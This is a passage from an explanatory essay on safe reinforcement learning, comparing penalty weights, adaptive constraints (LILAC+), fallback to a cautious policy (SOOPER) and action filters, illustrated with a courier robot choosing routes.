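A planning agent can test and raise its weight before acting, as a solver does, if it has a model of its environment. Before leaving the depot, the flooded courier could compute its best plan at a weight of 5 and find that the expected cost is 1. It would multiply the weight by 10 and re-plan, and at a weight of 50 the expected cost would be 0.1. It could then set off without having broken the limit. But this works only if the model already includes the flood, and the courier would need to repeat the test after every change. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (Jastrzębski and Pytlak, 2026) notes that updating schemes aim for the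 smallest weights that still ensure feasibility. A solver can use weights with so little margin because it can run the test again on the next problem.

### Predicting the change

Some shifts have warning signs. If heavy rain usually precedes a flood, a designer could raise the courier's penalty weight from 5 to 7 when such rain starts, and the courier would make no violating trips.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) applies this idea to limits instead of weights. The system, LILAC+, controls a simulated car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. It predicts these conditions from past transitions between them. When it predicts more danger, it requires larger gaps and lower closing speeds. It tightens these requirements further if conditions seem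 likely to change faster than the agent has adapted in the past. It also divides the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps and replaces any action that violates these limits with a cautious one.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 |

The fixed constraints achieved most of the reduction in violations. Adapting them removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations, a substantial improvement, and reduced the reward by another 8%. However, the detector read the current conditions directly from the simulator, which made prediction easier than it would be in practice. The experiment shows what an agent can do with accurate knowledge of its situation, but it did not test whether the agent could obtain that knowledge from its sensors.

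Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the constraints may be wrong if a change falls outside what the predictor covers. This limitation is serious for a penalty weight. A forecast of rain doesn't help predict that the courier is about to discover a new route, because the site and the weather stay the same and only the courier's abilities change.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Another way to avoid the first violation is to let the agent explore only while it can still return to safe behaviour. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or existing data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the run to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

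The forecast comes from a learned model of the dynamics and is higher where the model is uncertain. As the agent collects data, the uncertainty shrinks and the cautious policy has to intervene less often. The agent trains inside the model. Each run ends as soon as the cautious policy would intervene, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid interventions when it can earn more without them. This makes the problem unconstrained, so the designer doesn't need a penalty weight or a multiplier.

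For the courier, the cautious policy always takes the safe route if each trip is a separate run, because the shortcut's forecast cost of 1 exceeds the budget of 0.1. After the flood, the robot earns 4 per trip, a little less than the 4.6 of the best permitted mixture, and never violates the limit. The clearest advantage of a limit over a penalty weight is that no increase in the gain from violation can outweigh it. The rule compares only costs with the budget, so the robot would take the safe route even if the shortcut earned 16 or 1,000.

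Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method satisfies the constraint in every episode of learning. It stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five simulated tasks they tested, where the dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, it earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward while satisfying the constraint.

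The proof assumes that the cautious policy satisfies the constraint under every dynamics model the designer initially considers plausible, and that the true dynamics are among them. The tests covered shifts of this kind. If the flood also raised the safe route's cost to 0.2 per trip, falling back on that route would break the limit. The designer therefore still has to specify a set of environments, as with a uniformly exact weight. The set has to cover the possible costs and dynamics, but no longer every reward that a new task might offer.

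### Blocking actions

LILAC+ and SOOPER both end in a filter that checks an action before the agent carries it out. How reliable such a filter is depends on the kind of limit it enforces. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a constraint directly when its structure makes this possible, for example by building it into the output layer of a network. A cap on a motor's torque can be enforced this way, and it stays in force in any environment because it refers only to the command the agent sends. To enforce a cap on the expected number of collisions, however, a filter has to predict the consequences of each action, and those consequences can change with the environment.

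The forecasting filter in the diabetes simulations adapted to each patient's recent readings, which illustrates how much a filter depends on its forecast. A filter with an outdated model may block safe actions, and if it leaves none available, Tomashevskiy's guarantee no longer applies. It may also allow dangerous actions, which an agent that re-optimises will favour if they are rewarding.

Suppose the courier's filter predicts a cost of 0.05 for the muddy track, which earns 9 but has a true cost of 1. Before the flood, the best permitted mixture of the other routes earns 6.4, so a courier restrained only by the filter would take the track on every trip.

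A penalty on observed cost can correct this error. At a weight of 5, taking the track on every trip scores 9 − 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so a courier that learns from its observed costs would stop taking it. The filter can prevent violations that the penalty would only punish afterwards, and it does not become weaker when a new task offers a larger reward. Using both is therefore safer than using either alone, if their errors are independent. If the filter learned its forecasts from the same faulty sensor that records the cost, neither safeguard would stop the courier from taking the track.
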